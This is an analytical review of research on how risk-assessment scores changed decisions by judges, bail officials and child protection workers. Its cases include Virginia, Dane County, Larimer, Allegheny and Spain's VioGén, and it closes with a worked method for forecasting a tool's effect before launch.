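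Stevenson and Doleac measured the change in the total using difference-in-differences, as Albright did in Kentucky. They compared defendants who were eligible for the score with those who were not, such as people convicted of assault or burglary. Their data covered about 64,600 sentences from the two years before and the two years after the launch.

Incarceration of eligible defendants rose by 1.0 percentage point relative to ineligible defendants, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7, so the tool almost certainly did not produce the large reduction the legislature wanted. Sentences may have become about 4% longer, though this estimate is also uncertain.

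Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The results depend on what diversion means for people facing prison, so the table shows two versions.

| Change in incarceration rate | What happened | Full compliance, with no jail for anyone diverted | Full compliance, with a year in jail for those facing prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible defendants | up 1 point (not significant) | down 19 points | down 7 points |
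| Under-23s, relative to older defendants | up 4 to 5 points | up 12 points | up 8 points |
| Black defendants, relative to white | no clear change | up 3 points | no change |

The Virginia tool could recommend leniency but never incarceration, and judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The formula for net change given earlier would not have predicted that rise, because it implies that such a tool will reduce incarceration or, at worst, change nothing for anyone. Forecasts for a tool that recommends only leniency should therefore count a missing recommendation as a harsh one.

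Virginia's risk tool for sexual offences could only authorise longer sentences. Depending on the defendant's score, it raised the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Defendants just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But after Virginia adopted the tool, the average sentence for people convicted of rape fell by about 24%, and their incarceration rate fell by five percentage points. Sentences for sexual assault rose, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*.

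Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency safer for them, because they could point to the score if the person offended again. This fits the theory that recommendations protect judges from blame, as they may have done in Kentucky. Another possible explanation is that judges had assumed every rapist was high-risk until the tool put some in the lowest category. The tool ranked offenders without giving their chances of reoffending, which makes the second explanation a little less likely.

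### Why reoffending did not fall either

A score could reduce crime without changing the number of people behind bars if judges incarcerated riskier people and released safer ones. Sentences in Virginia did become more closely tied to predicted risk, but the results don't suggest that the tool made the public safer. The share of eligible defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points relative to other defendants. This rise is not statistically significant in the main comparison, though it is with six or eight years of data.

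One reason is that the score was not very informative. If we pick one person who reoffended and one who did not, the score ranks the first as riskier 58% of the time, while a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with more data, including race, and it was right only 59% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found figures of 64% to 73% for bail tools. Predicting reoffending was harder in Virginia because everyone scored there had committed a similar kind of crime.

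The possible gain was therefore small. Among defendants who were not incarcerated, the riskiest tenth were about 14 percentage points more likely than the safest tenth to be convicted of a new felony within three years. If, for every hundred defendants, judges incarcerated five from the riskiest tenth instead of five from the safest, they would prevent at most 0.7 convictions. The study could easily have missed an effect that small, although its estimates point in the opposite direction.

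Incarceration did prevent crime, so the result can't be explained by prison making people more likely to reoffend. Defendants just above the cut-off, who served more time, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than those just below it.

Another reason is that judges did not want to incarcerate the young. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, more than the nine points for five or more earlier prison or jail terms. But among defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did. The tool still made judges harsher toward the young than they had been, but much less so than if they had always followed its recommendations.

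Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges misjudged risk. Courts have long treated young people as less responsible for their crimes, and every American state has a separate justice system for children. A judge who knows that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend may still think that prison would be unjust. If so, a more accurate score won't change the decision, and simulations such as the one by Kleinberg and colleagues may overstate what better predictions can achieve, because they count some deliberate leniency as error. The problem should be smaller in bail decisions, where the law often allows judges to consider only risk, but Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers there too.

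### Race in Virginia

Black defendants had higher scores than white defendants, mainly because of differences in earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. Among defendants facing prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Critics of risk scores would expect this to widen the racial gap in sentencing.

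Across the state, the risk score apparently did not widen racial disparities in sentencing. The relative incarceration rate of Black defendants did not clearly change, although Stevenson and Doleac could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in the relative length of their sentences. The likely reason is that judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, and a biased score does less additional harm when the decisions it influences are already biased in the same direction. After the launch, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than those of white defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

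In the 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac picked out the judges whose sentences jumped most at the cut-off, and who therefore seemed to use the tool most. In their courts, the incarceration rate of Black defendants rose by about four percentage points relative to white defendants, and their relative sentence length rose by about 17%. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more willing to excuse a high score if the defendant was white. The incarceration estimate could be due to chance, and some judges will have ended up in this group by luck. Ho's study found a similar pattern for low scores, where judges more often rejected a recommendation of probation if the defendant was Black.

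### How the effect faded

The jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and had shrunk by the third. In most later periods, Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have forgotten their training, or they may have tried the score and decided it was no use. One judge told researchers that he or she didn't go to psychics either, and in a statewide survey only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score.

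Kentucky's judges also gradually returned to their old habits. An agency that measures a score's influence in the first year will probably overestimate its lasting effect.

### The Dane County trial

Researchers in Virginia had to infer what judges would have done without the score. In Dane County, a court clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and the Commissioner saw the PSA printout only if the number was even. Only the clerk knew which number would come next, so prosecutors could not arrange for the Commissioner to see a particular defendant's score.

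Imai and colleagues analysed the first year of the trial, counting only each person's first hearing. This left 1,891 cases, all decided by one judge. The judge gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout (74.8%) and in 705 of the 948 cases with it (74.4%). Cash bonds of over $1,000 were also about equally common, at 11.2% without the printout and 11.9% with it.

As described earlier, small changes in both directions offset each other in these totals. Together they come to about five decisions in a hundred. The printout's effect may also have differed by sex. Women received signature bonds 84% of the time with the printout and 79% without it, while men received them 72% of the time with it and 74% without it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

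The trial was also too small to be conclusive, since it could easily have missed a change of less than about six points. It tested only one judge, and results might differ with a more trusting one.

### Did the judge decide better with the printout?

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same trial to ask whether the printout helped the judge choose the right people for cash bail. They counted it as a mistake if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, which was also the main obstacle for Kleinberg and colleagues.

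Random assignment lets us compare the number of mistakes in the two halves of the trial, even though we can't count all the mistakes in either. Both halves should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of these people received a signature bond in the half with the printout, more of them must have received cash bail. The method assumes that the printout affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

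The totals that Imai and colleagues published are enough for a simple version of the calculation:

| Share of all cases | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then missed court | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Signature bond, attended court | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

For missed court dates, the printout increased wrongly lenient decisions by 0.2 points and unnecessary cash bail by about 0.6 points, so mistakes rose by about 0.8 points in total. For new crimes, mistakes fell by about 1.7 points. The margin of error is roughly seven points either way, so neither change is distinguishable from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues used more sophisticated methods and also found no significant improvement.

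The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse. These comparisons depend on how bad a county considers each kind of mistake. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA's recommendations were probably too severe unless the county considered a new crime very harmful, and a county that did might prefer the tool's decisions.

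This could explain why the printout did not help. The judge moved slightly toward a tool that was less accurate than the judge, so we should not expect much improvement. We can infer less from this result about courts like the one Angelova and colleagues studied, where the algorithm was more accurate than most of the judges.

### Texas and the pooled studies

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared people booked into jail just before and just after a large Texas county introduced a bail score. After the change, judges released more people without money bail, and fewer people stayed in jail before trial. Poor defendants seem to have benefited most. Violent reoffending did not rise significantly, though nonviolent reoffending may have risen slightly.

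This is also a regression discontinuity, but the cut-off is a date. It works well if nothing else changed at about the same time. It measures the effect when the tool is newest, which is when the effects in Virginia and Kentucky were largest.

Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. In those studies, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). An odds ratio of 0.63 means that the odds of incarceration with the tool are 63% of the odds without it. In a court that locks up half of its defendants, the odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying by 0.63 gives an incarceration rate of about 39%. In a court that locks up 20%, the rate would fall to about 14%.

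Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a fall from 50% to 39% would be a major success for any bail reform. The better reason not to rely on the figure is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts often introduce a score together with other reforms, as Kentucky did when it told police to issue more citations, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the score's effects with those of the other reforms. Stronger study designs probably help explain why the careful comparison in Virginia and the randomised trial in Dane County both found almost no net change.

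### How modest are the effects?

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. They find no evidence that judges rely on the scores too much, and think this should calm fears of automation bias. They point out that judges often override the scores and that judges in Virginia used the state's scores less over time.

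Their first conclusion is reasonable for the total number of people in jail or prison, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They describe the Dane County trial as "reasonably powered", but with 1,891 cases, its result is compatible with anything from a four-point fall to a four-point rise in cash bail. Their review also leaves out the Texas study and Albright's evidence that a recommendation changed bail decisions in Kentucky.

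In Virginia, the effect at the cut-off was substantial for individual defendants. Two people with nearly identical records could expect sentences almost two months apart, when the average was less than eleven months, because one scored a point higher. An effect this large can matter to thousands of people without showing up in the statewide total.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion about over-reliance is even weaker. A judge can override a tool often and still follow it in the wrong cases. They report that the Dane County judge followed the PSA about 70% of the time, but the judge agreed with it about as often without seeing it. Even if every decision that the PSA changed had been a mistake, the experiment would probably not have detected the harm.

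Virginia provides some direct evidence of misplaced reliance. A tick means that the defendant belongs to a group with a lower average risk, so a judge who reads only the cover page is right to give it some weight. But near the cut-off the tick gives almost no information about the individual, which the judge could have seen by checking the exact score on another page. The jump in sentences suggests that some judges either did not check the score or gave the tick more weight than the score. But their reliance on the tick seems to have worn off within a few years, which is not what we would expect if judges had become complacent.

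## What happened to investigations when child protection agencies adopted scores

Risk scores hardly changed how many people courts in Virginia and Dane County locked up or required to pay cash bail. In a randomised trial at a Colorado child protection agency, workers likewise investigated about as many families with a score as without one. But children seem to have had fewer injuries afterwards when workers had a score while handling their reports. If so, a score can change what happens to people even when it does not bring officials' decisions closer to its predictions.

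### Choosing which reports to investigate

American child protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and investigate about half of them, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). An investigator visits the home, and the agency may then offer services or, in extreme cases, place the child in foster care. When an agency closes a report without investigating, the family often never learns that anyone reported them. Closing the wrong report can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation can be intrusive and even traumatic.

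Like Allegheny County's tool, most of the tools discussed below use a scale from 1 to 20 to predict a child's risk of removal from home within two years. In the Colorado trial, that risk was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20. Given one child whom the authorities later removed and one whom they did not, the score ranks the removed child higher 76% of the time. The equivalent figure for Virginia's sentencing score, which predicted reoffending, was 58%.

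The score leaves out the current allegation and mainly summarises the family's past contact with the agency. A child with no record can therefore get a very low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate. Another child can get a 20 because of a long family history, although the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. A high risk of removal also doesn't mean a new investigation will help. The Colorado agency had already investigated, during the previous year, 30% of the children with the highest score.

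### Showing a score and setting a default

The Colorado workers saw a score without a recommendation. Allegheny County also sets a default for the highest and lowest scores. The county's Department of Human Services explains the rules in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). If the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, the worker sees the label "high-risk protocol" and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects closing the report. The worker does not see the score in either case. Supervisors regularly override both defaults.

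The county has also changed what the score predicts. The first model predicted new reports as well as removals, but people can report a family again for reasons other than serious abuse. In December 2018, the county launched a second version that predicts only removals (Vaithianathan, Jiang and colleagues, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019).

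Before the county had a tool, its workers investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones without investigating. A default that every worker followed could have changed nearly 50 of every 100 decisions at the bottom of the scale and 25 of every 100 at the top. After the tool launched, the investigation rate fell for the lowest-risk reports and rose for the highest-risk ones.

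Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the early mandatory screen-ins, according to a study the department cites, or about a third, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures. Workers had been investigating about three quarters of the highest-risk reports before the mandatory screen-in label existed, so the label did not cause all the investigations in cases where supervisors did not override it.

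### Fewer injuries without more investigations

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in Larimer County, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Households that were reported again kept the same random assignment, so the agency never saw scores for most of the comparison group during the trial.

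Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. After hearing the caller's account, a team member looked up the family in the tool, which showed either the scores or a notice that none was available. The team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision. Teams wrote down the score in 73% of the cases where they could see it, and they may have looked at it more often.

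Whether or not teams had the score, they investigated about 30% of children. Having the score did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. Without it, they investigated children at the top and bottom of the scale at similar rates, and the score hardly changed this. Someone who looked only at decisions would have concluded that the workers ignored the tool.

Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from the whole state. They counted six kinds of visit that are more common among maltreated children, starting 30 days after the report:

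| Visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | down 6.9 (13%) |
| Injuries | 16.6 | down 3.4 (21%) |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | down 1.6 (12%) |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | down 3.4 (44%) |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | down 0.5 (34%) |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | down 0.2 (16%) |

All six estimates point in the same direction, but none is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The falls in injuries and in drug and alcohol exposure come closest. An index that combines the six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results.

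Much of the improvement was among the worst-affected children. The score reduced a child's chance of being in the top 1% of the harm index by about 60%. That top 1% is only about 47 children, so a few families with frequent hospital visits could greatly affect the result. The score had no clear effect on new reports to the agency or on removals, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

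### How a score could redirect attention

Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it saved the teams some work. Workers could already look up nearly everything the model used, but a family's history can be long and disorganised. With the score as a summary, the team could spend more of its effort on information the model didn't use, such as what the caller had just described.

The teams' notes offer some support for this. With the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to about 63%, and the share with words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" rose from 65% to about 69%. The changes are small, but the health benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, where extra attention should matter most. These were cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital.

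There is also evidence that the teams chose better when they saw the scores. The agency did not investigate the children whose reports it closed, so their later hospital visits show how well the teams had identified the safe ones. Harm among these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the comparison group.

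Teams could choose better without following the score. Suppose a team investigates 30 families in every hundred, 15 with high scores and 15 with low scores. When the team can see the scores, it still investigates 15 of each but replaces five of the original families with five others that have similar scores and are in more danger now. Ten families get a different decision, while the investigation rate and the agreement rate stay the same.

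This is a problem for the upper limit on gross change given earlier, the share of cases where the official and the tool would disagree. That limit assumes a score can only move decisions toward the score. If a score also redirects the official's attention, it can change decisions in cases where the official and the tool would have agreed anyway.

But this explanation works only if investigations are remarkably effective. Random assignment should have given both groups the same average risk of harm. If the 70% of children whose reports the teams closed were safer than their counterparts by 0.06 standard deviations, the 30% they investigated must have been in more danger than theirs, by about 0.14. Yet harm fell by 0.05 across all children, which implies that even the investigated children ended up slightly better off than their counterparts. The visits would therefore have had to prevent all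 the additional harm. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that chance exaggerated some of these estimates.

Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that the number itself matters less than the reminder to think about the family's history. In about 11% of the cases assigned to receive a score, the display was temporarily unavailable, and those children did no better than the comparison group. This suggests that workers had to see the score for it to help, but the group was too small for a reliable test.

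Caseworkers in Douglas County looked at the score after an initial assessment, when less of the discussion remained for it to influence. This timing may help explain why the transcripts contain so few changed decisions. If the score changed what caseworkers paid attention to, that would also be hard to find in a transcript, because people don't usually say that a score prompted them to ask about a sibling.

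Several of the Larimer results have changed between drafts. The fall in injuries is 21% in the main results table and the conclusion, but still 29% in the abstract. An earlier draft reported that workers with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed from the analysis 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool. Earlier drafts also reported strong evidence that the score narrowed differences in harm between social groups, but a software error had produced that result. The corrected estimates still suggest narrower gaps, but they are not statistically significant.

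A mandatory rule like Allegheny's might not have added much in Larimer. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports were closed by teams that couldn't see the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was about 0.1. They closed about as many of these reports either way, but seem to have chosen safer ones when they had the score. Requiring them to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have meant many more visits, mostly to children whose risk turned out to be ordinary.

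### More foster care in Northampton County

In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues randomised whether supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score with the usual case records. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, officials' decisions moved toward it, with more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. Providing the score also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

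The fall in later reports is encouraging, but it is harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. Children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported, so the additional placements could explain some of the decline even if the children were no safer. Services may also have helped families who stayed together.

The Larimer and Allegheny scores predict foster care placements, so showing them to people who influence placements risks changing the outcome they predict. Suppose 40 of every 100 children with a score of 20 would enter foster care without the tool. If officials see the score and place 50, the tool will look more accurate, and a developer who retrains the model on the new records will build the officials' reaction into it. Larimer and Allegheny reduce this risk by not showing the score to the investigators who decide what happens after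 a visit.

### A score that only morning teams could see

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States. From December 2021, because of a technical limitation, the county's software could display the risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. At each one-hour meeting, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers discussed up to four reports. Morning teams saw the score with a risk category and a colour from green to red.

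The county's records from October 2020 to September 2023 contain about 130,000 observations, each for one child in one report. The main estimates use either 6,845 or about 22,800 observations. The table gives the estimated change in the investigation rate in percentage points, adjusted for supervisor, date, allegation and other differences.

| Predicted risk | Team could see the score | Team used the score |
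|---|---|---|
| Very low | down 3.7 | down 1.8 |
| Low | down 4.0 | down 9.1 |
| Medium | down 2.2 | down 8.6 |
| High | up 4.8 | down 4.2 |
| Very high | up 1.6 | down 1.7 |

In both columns, teams appear to have investigated fewer low-risk families, but the results for high-risk families differ. The second column is the weaker comparison because teams chose when to consult the score and may have done so in unusual cases. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families without increasing them for high-risk ones. They also find that low-risk families became more likely to get an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation.

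Even the low-risk result is uncertain. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same for both. Since the score seems to have reduced investigations of low-risk families, something else must have made the morning teams stricter or their cases more serious. It is unclear whether the gap existed before the launch, because the county's time records for that period were too unreliable to separate morning and afternoon meetings.

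The effects appeared mostly in the early months and then faded, even as teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either learned from the score or learned to disregard it. If they had learned from it, the study's comparison would understate the score's continuing influence. Workers signed up for meetings to suit their own schedules, so someone who learned from the score in a morning meeting could apply the lesson in an afternoon meeting without it. But most workers attended only a few meetings a month, which gave them little chance to learn how the score worked.

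The colours may have had a small effect of their own. Teams investigated more families and chose the formal track more often when scores were just above the cutoff between orange and red than when they were just below it. But this may be a coincidence, because two of the other three colour changes made no clear difference, and at the third, from "very low" to "low", teams investigated fewer families.

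### Race and the Allegheny default

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to its child protection agency involve a Black child. Before the county introduced its tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The researchers later calculated the scores these children would have received, and among children with the same score the gap was six points.

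*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared these gaps before and after the launch, using reports from 2010 to 2020. The overall gap in investigations narrowed by 3.3 points, or about 30%, and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Both gaps narrowed mostly among high-risk reports, where the default applied.

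A before-and-after comparison could pick up other changes in how the county treated Black families. To check the result for removals, the researchers used reports that allege abuse, as Pennsylvania defines it, as a comparison group. State law requires an investigation of every such report, so the tool can't affect whether the county investigates. The result was similar.

The racial gap in investigations can narrow even as more Black families are investigated. If workers investigate 85% of high-scoring Black children and 75% of high-scoring white children, a default that raises both rates to 88% eliminates the gap. High-risk investigations in Allegheny rose overall, so some of the narrowing there may have happened this way.

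The default in Kentucky widened a racial gap, mainly because judges in counties with more Black defendants responded less to it. Differences between counties could not have this effect in Allegheny, where one county office screens all the reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that racial gaps varied less from worker to worker after the score was launched.

They argue that both Black and white children benefited, because workers made fewer mistakes both in closing reports and in investigating families. But they judge mistakes by whether the authorities later removed the child. An investigation can itself lead to a removal, which would make the investigation look justified. Hospital records, like those from Larimer County, would be a more independent test.

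In Larimer, the score appears to have narrowed the racial gap in investigations among children with below-median scores. Without the score, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child in this group than another child, and with it the gap almost disappeared. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills estimate that choosing families by score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams carried out.

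### The developers' part in the research

The people who built these tools also helped produce much of this evidence. Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that developed the Larimer tool, helped design the Allegheny one, and co-wrote both the Allegheny race study and the study of morning meetings. She and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also co-wrote the race study, lead a research programme on such tools, and the Larimer trial was part of it.

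The Larimer tool's developers, who did not include Grimon and Mills, supplied the scores and ran the random assignment. The developers made coding errors that overwrote the original assignment of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. An attempted correction moved another 80 children from the comparison group into the group with scores and made some large families more likely to get a score. Grimon and Mills adjusted for these problems, and most of their checks gave similar results.

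None of this shows that the findings are biased, and Vaithianathan is an author of the study with the least impressive results, where the effects were small and faded. Still, developers who study their own tools have an interest in the tools' success and make many choices about data and methods. A team with no connection to the tool should try to replicate the injury result in particular.

### Why the changes appeared at different levels of risk

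The studies disagree about which families a score affects most:

| | Who decided | What they decided | Where decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larimer | Team of about six | Whether to investigate | Among families with similar scores |
| Western county | Supervisor and up to three caseworkers | Whether to investigate, and how formally | Mainly low risk |
| Northampton | Supervisor | Which cases needed closer scrutiny | Highest risk |
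| Allegheny | Call worker and supervisor, with a default | Whether to investigate | Both ends, with the racial effect at high risk |

The stage of the decision probably explains part of this. When a team decides whether to investigate, the allegation may determine the decision regardless of the score. A high score can't justify an investigation if the caller describes nothing that counts as maltreatment, but a low score can reassure a team that is unsure about a minor allegation. The change would then occur mainly among low-scoring cases, as in the western county. The Northampton supervisors were deciding how much scrutiny a case needed. A high score is a good reason to look more closely, which can uncover grounds for services or a placement.

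The Northampton scores went to supervisors, which may also matter. A supervisor worried by a score of 20 could act on it, whereas a worried team member in Larimer had to persuade the rest of the team. Group discussion may weaken a score's influence while giving people more chances to raise something the model left out. Larger teams in Larimer seemed to benefit slightly more from the score, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Allegheny differs from both because its default gives workers a reason to investigate high-scoring families even if the score has not changed their minds.

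Time pressure differs less clearly between the studies. Teams in the western county had up to four reports to finish in an hour, or about 15 minutes for each, and most discussions in Larimer were shorter than that. But Larimer's teams had more opportunity to spend longer on a difficult report, and the health benefits were concentrated in the quarter of Larimer's discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes.

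## How to forecast the change and test it after launch

The child protection studies differ too much for any agency to use another's result as its own forecast. But before launch, an agency can measure how often its officials disagree with the tool and use a range of switching rates from places with similar tools. Once officials start using the scores, the agency can replace those rates with its own.

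### Scoring cases in silence

To make the forecast, the agency first runs a silent period of perhaps six months. Staff score every case but withhold the scores from the officials who decide, as Dane County did with half of its cases. The agency records each decision beside the tool's hidden recommendation and calculates two shares of all cases. The first, a, is the share in which the tool recommends a restriction but the official does not impose one. The second, b, is the share in which the official imposes a restriction that the tool does not recommend.

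If the tool gives a score without a recommendation, the agency has to pick a cut-off before it can count disagreements. One reasonable choice is the score at which the tool would restrict as many people as officials do now. That makes a and b equal, because the tool would restrict one new person for each person it would release. The forecast net change is then zero if officials switch equally often in both directions.

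During the silent period, staff can also compare a sample of scores with the original records. This might have caught the software fault in Allegheny County before any call worker saw a wrong score. But a silent period cannot show whether staff will adjust their answers to change the recommendation, as some pretrial officers did in Virginia. Staff have no reason to do this while the result is hidden.

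### Choosing the switching rates

No official has seen the score yet, so the switching rates must come from other agencies.

| Type of tool | Evidence | Starting range |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | Douglas County teams changed two decisions; Larimer teams did not move toward the score | 0% to 10% |
| Recommendation | 15% and 23% in Dane County, about zero and 10% in Utah | 0% to 25% |
| Default that officials must give a reason to override | 22% in Kentucky, but 12% to 43% depending on the defendant's score | 10% to 45% |

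These ranges are rough judgments based on a few places. Supervisors in Northampton County received only a score and still sent more of the highest-risk children to foster care, so 10% may be too low for extreme scores.

The agency then adjusts for whatever is unusual about its own officials and cases. If local judges require cash bail in every domestic violence case, the switching rate for lenient recommendations in those cases will be close to zero. But judges in the courts studied also had cases in which no recommendation would change their decision, and the average rates already reflect this. A forecaster who assumes no switching for every serious charge and then applies the Dane County average to the rest counts the same resistance twice.

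The effect of experience is harder to quantify. Newer call workers' decisions match the scores more closely than their senior colleagues' decisions do, but we don't know how much their switching rates differ. An agency with many recent recruits could raise the top of its forecast range without changing its central estimate.

A heavy caseload probably increases switching when overriding a recommendation takes extra work. If officials can ignore the recommendation without explanation, forecasters have little basis for adjusting for caseload, because experiments on time pressure disagree about the direction of the effect.

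### A forecast for an invented county

Suppose the fictional Alder County plans to give its magistrates a bail recommendation that they can ignore without giving a reason. Before launch, staff run the tool on 2,000 hearings without showing the magistrates the results. The magistrates impose cash bail in 45% of the hearings, and the tool recommends it in 30%.

| Input | Middle value | Range | Basis |
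|---|---|---|---|
| a: only the tool would impose cash bail | 10% | 9% to 11% | Measured |
| b: only the magistrate does | 25% | 23% to 27% | Measured |
| Part of b that is domestic violence cases | 5% | – | Measured |
| Switching rate in those cases | 0% | – | Assumed from the magistrates' fixed practice |
| s_a | 8% | 0% to 15% | Assumed from Dane County and Utah |
| s_b in all other cases | 16% | 10% to 30% | Assumed from the same trials, with a higher top because half the magistrates are new |
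| Share of the early effect left after two years | 75% | 50% to 100% | Assumed from fading elsewhere |

Excluding the domestic violence cases leaves b at 20 percentage points. The middle forecast for gross change is therefore 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.04, or four percentage points. The first term is a 0.8-point rise in cash bail and the second is a 3.2-point fall, for a net fall of 2.4 points.

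| | First year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gross change | 4 points (2 to 7.5) | 3 points (1 to 7.5) |
| Net fall in cash bail | 2.4 points (0.5 to 6) | 1.8 points (0.25 to 6) |

The fall would be largest if magistrates ignored all the harsh advice and followed 30% of the lenient advice. The range is wider after two years because the effects of scores faded at very different speeds in Kentucky, Virginia and the western child protection county. The ranges leave out the sampling error in a and b, which matters much less than the uncertainty about switching.

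Alder County holds 4,000 hearings a year, so in the first year about 160 people would get a different decision and about 96 fewer people would face cash bail. These figures exclude any decisions that change because the score redirects a magistrate's attention, as may have happened in Larimer County.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Alder County's magistrates match the hidden recommendation in 65% of cases and disagree with it in the other 35% (a plus b). If they switched to the recommendation in a fifth of those disagreements, agreement would rise by seven points, to 72%. But 65 of those 72 points would not be deference, because the magistrates already made the same decisions without seeing the recommendation.

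As long as nobody reacts against the tool:

Switching rate = (agreement with the tool visible − unaided agreement) / (1 − unaided agreement)

The same final agreement can therefore reflect very different amounts of deference:

| Unaided agreement | Switching rate if final agreement is 95% | Switching rate if final agreement is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 86% | 97% |
| 80% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
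| 94% | 17% | 83% |

### Spain's VioGén

Critics of automated decisions often cite VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks the woman questions, and the software produces a risk level, from none to extreme, that determines how much police protection she gets. Police have made more than 7.1 million of these assessments since 2007, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

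Officers leave the risk level computed by VioGén unchanged in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The audit concludes that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system". Elsewhere, it misreports the figure as 95% of officers. The 95% of cases doesn't show how many officers make changes, since every officer could change one score in 20 or a few officers could change many.

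None of these accounts reports how often officers would have chosen the same level without the software, so the 95% figure doesn't show how many of them defer to it. If they would have chosen the same level 94% of the time, they would be giving way in only 17% of disagreements, about as often as bail officials do. But officers choosing among five levels are unlikely to match the software that often on their own, so Eticas is probably right that many of them defer. The 95% figure also describes an older version of the system. Spain introduced a new protocol in June 2025, after what *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025) describes as questions about the system's effectiveness.

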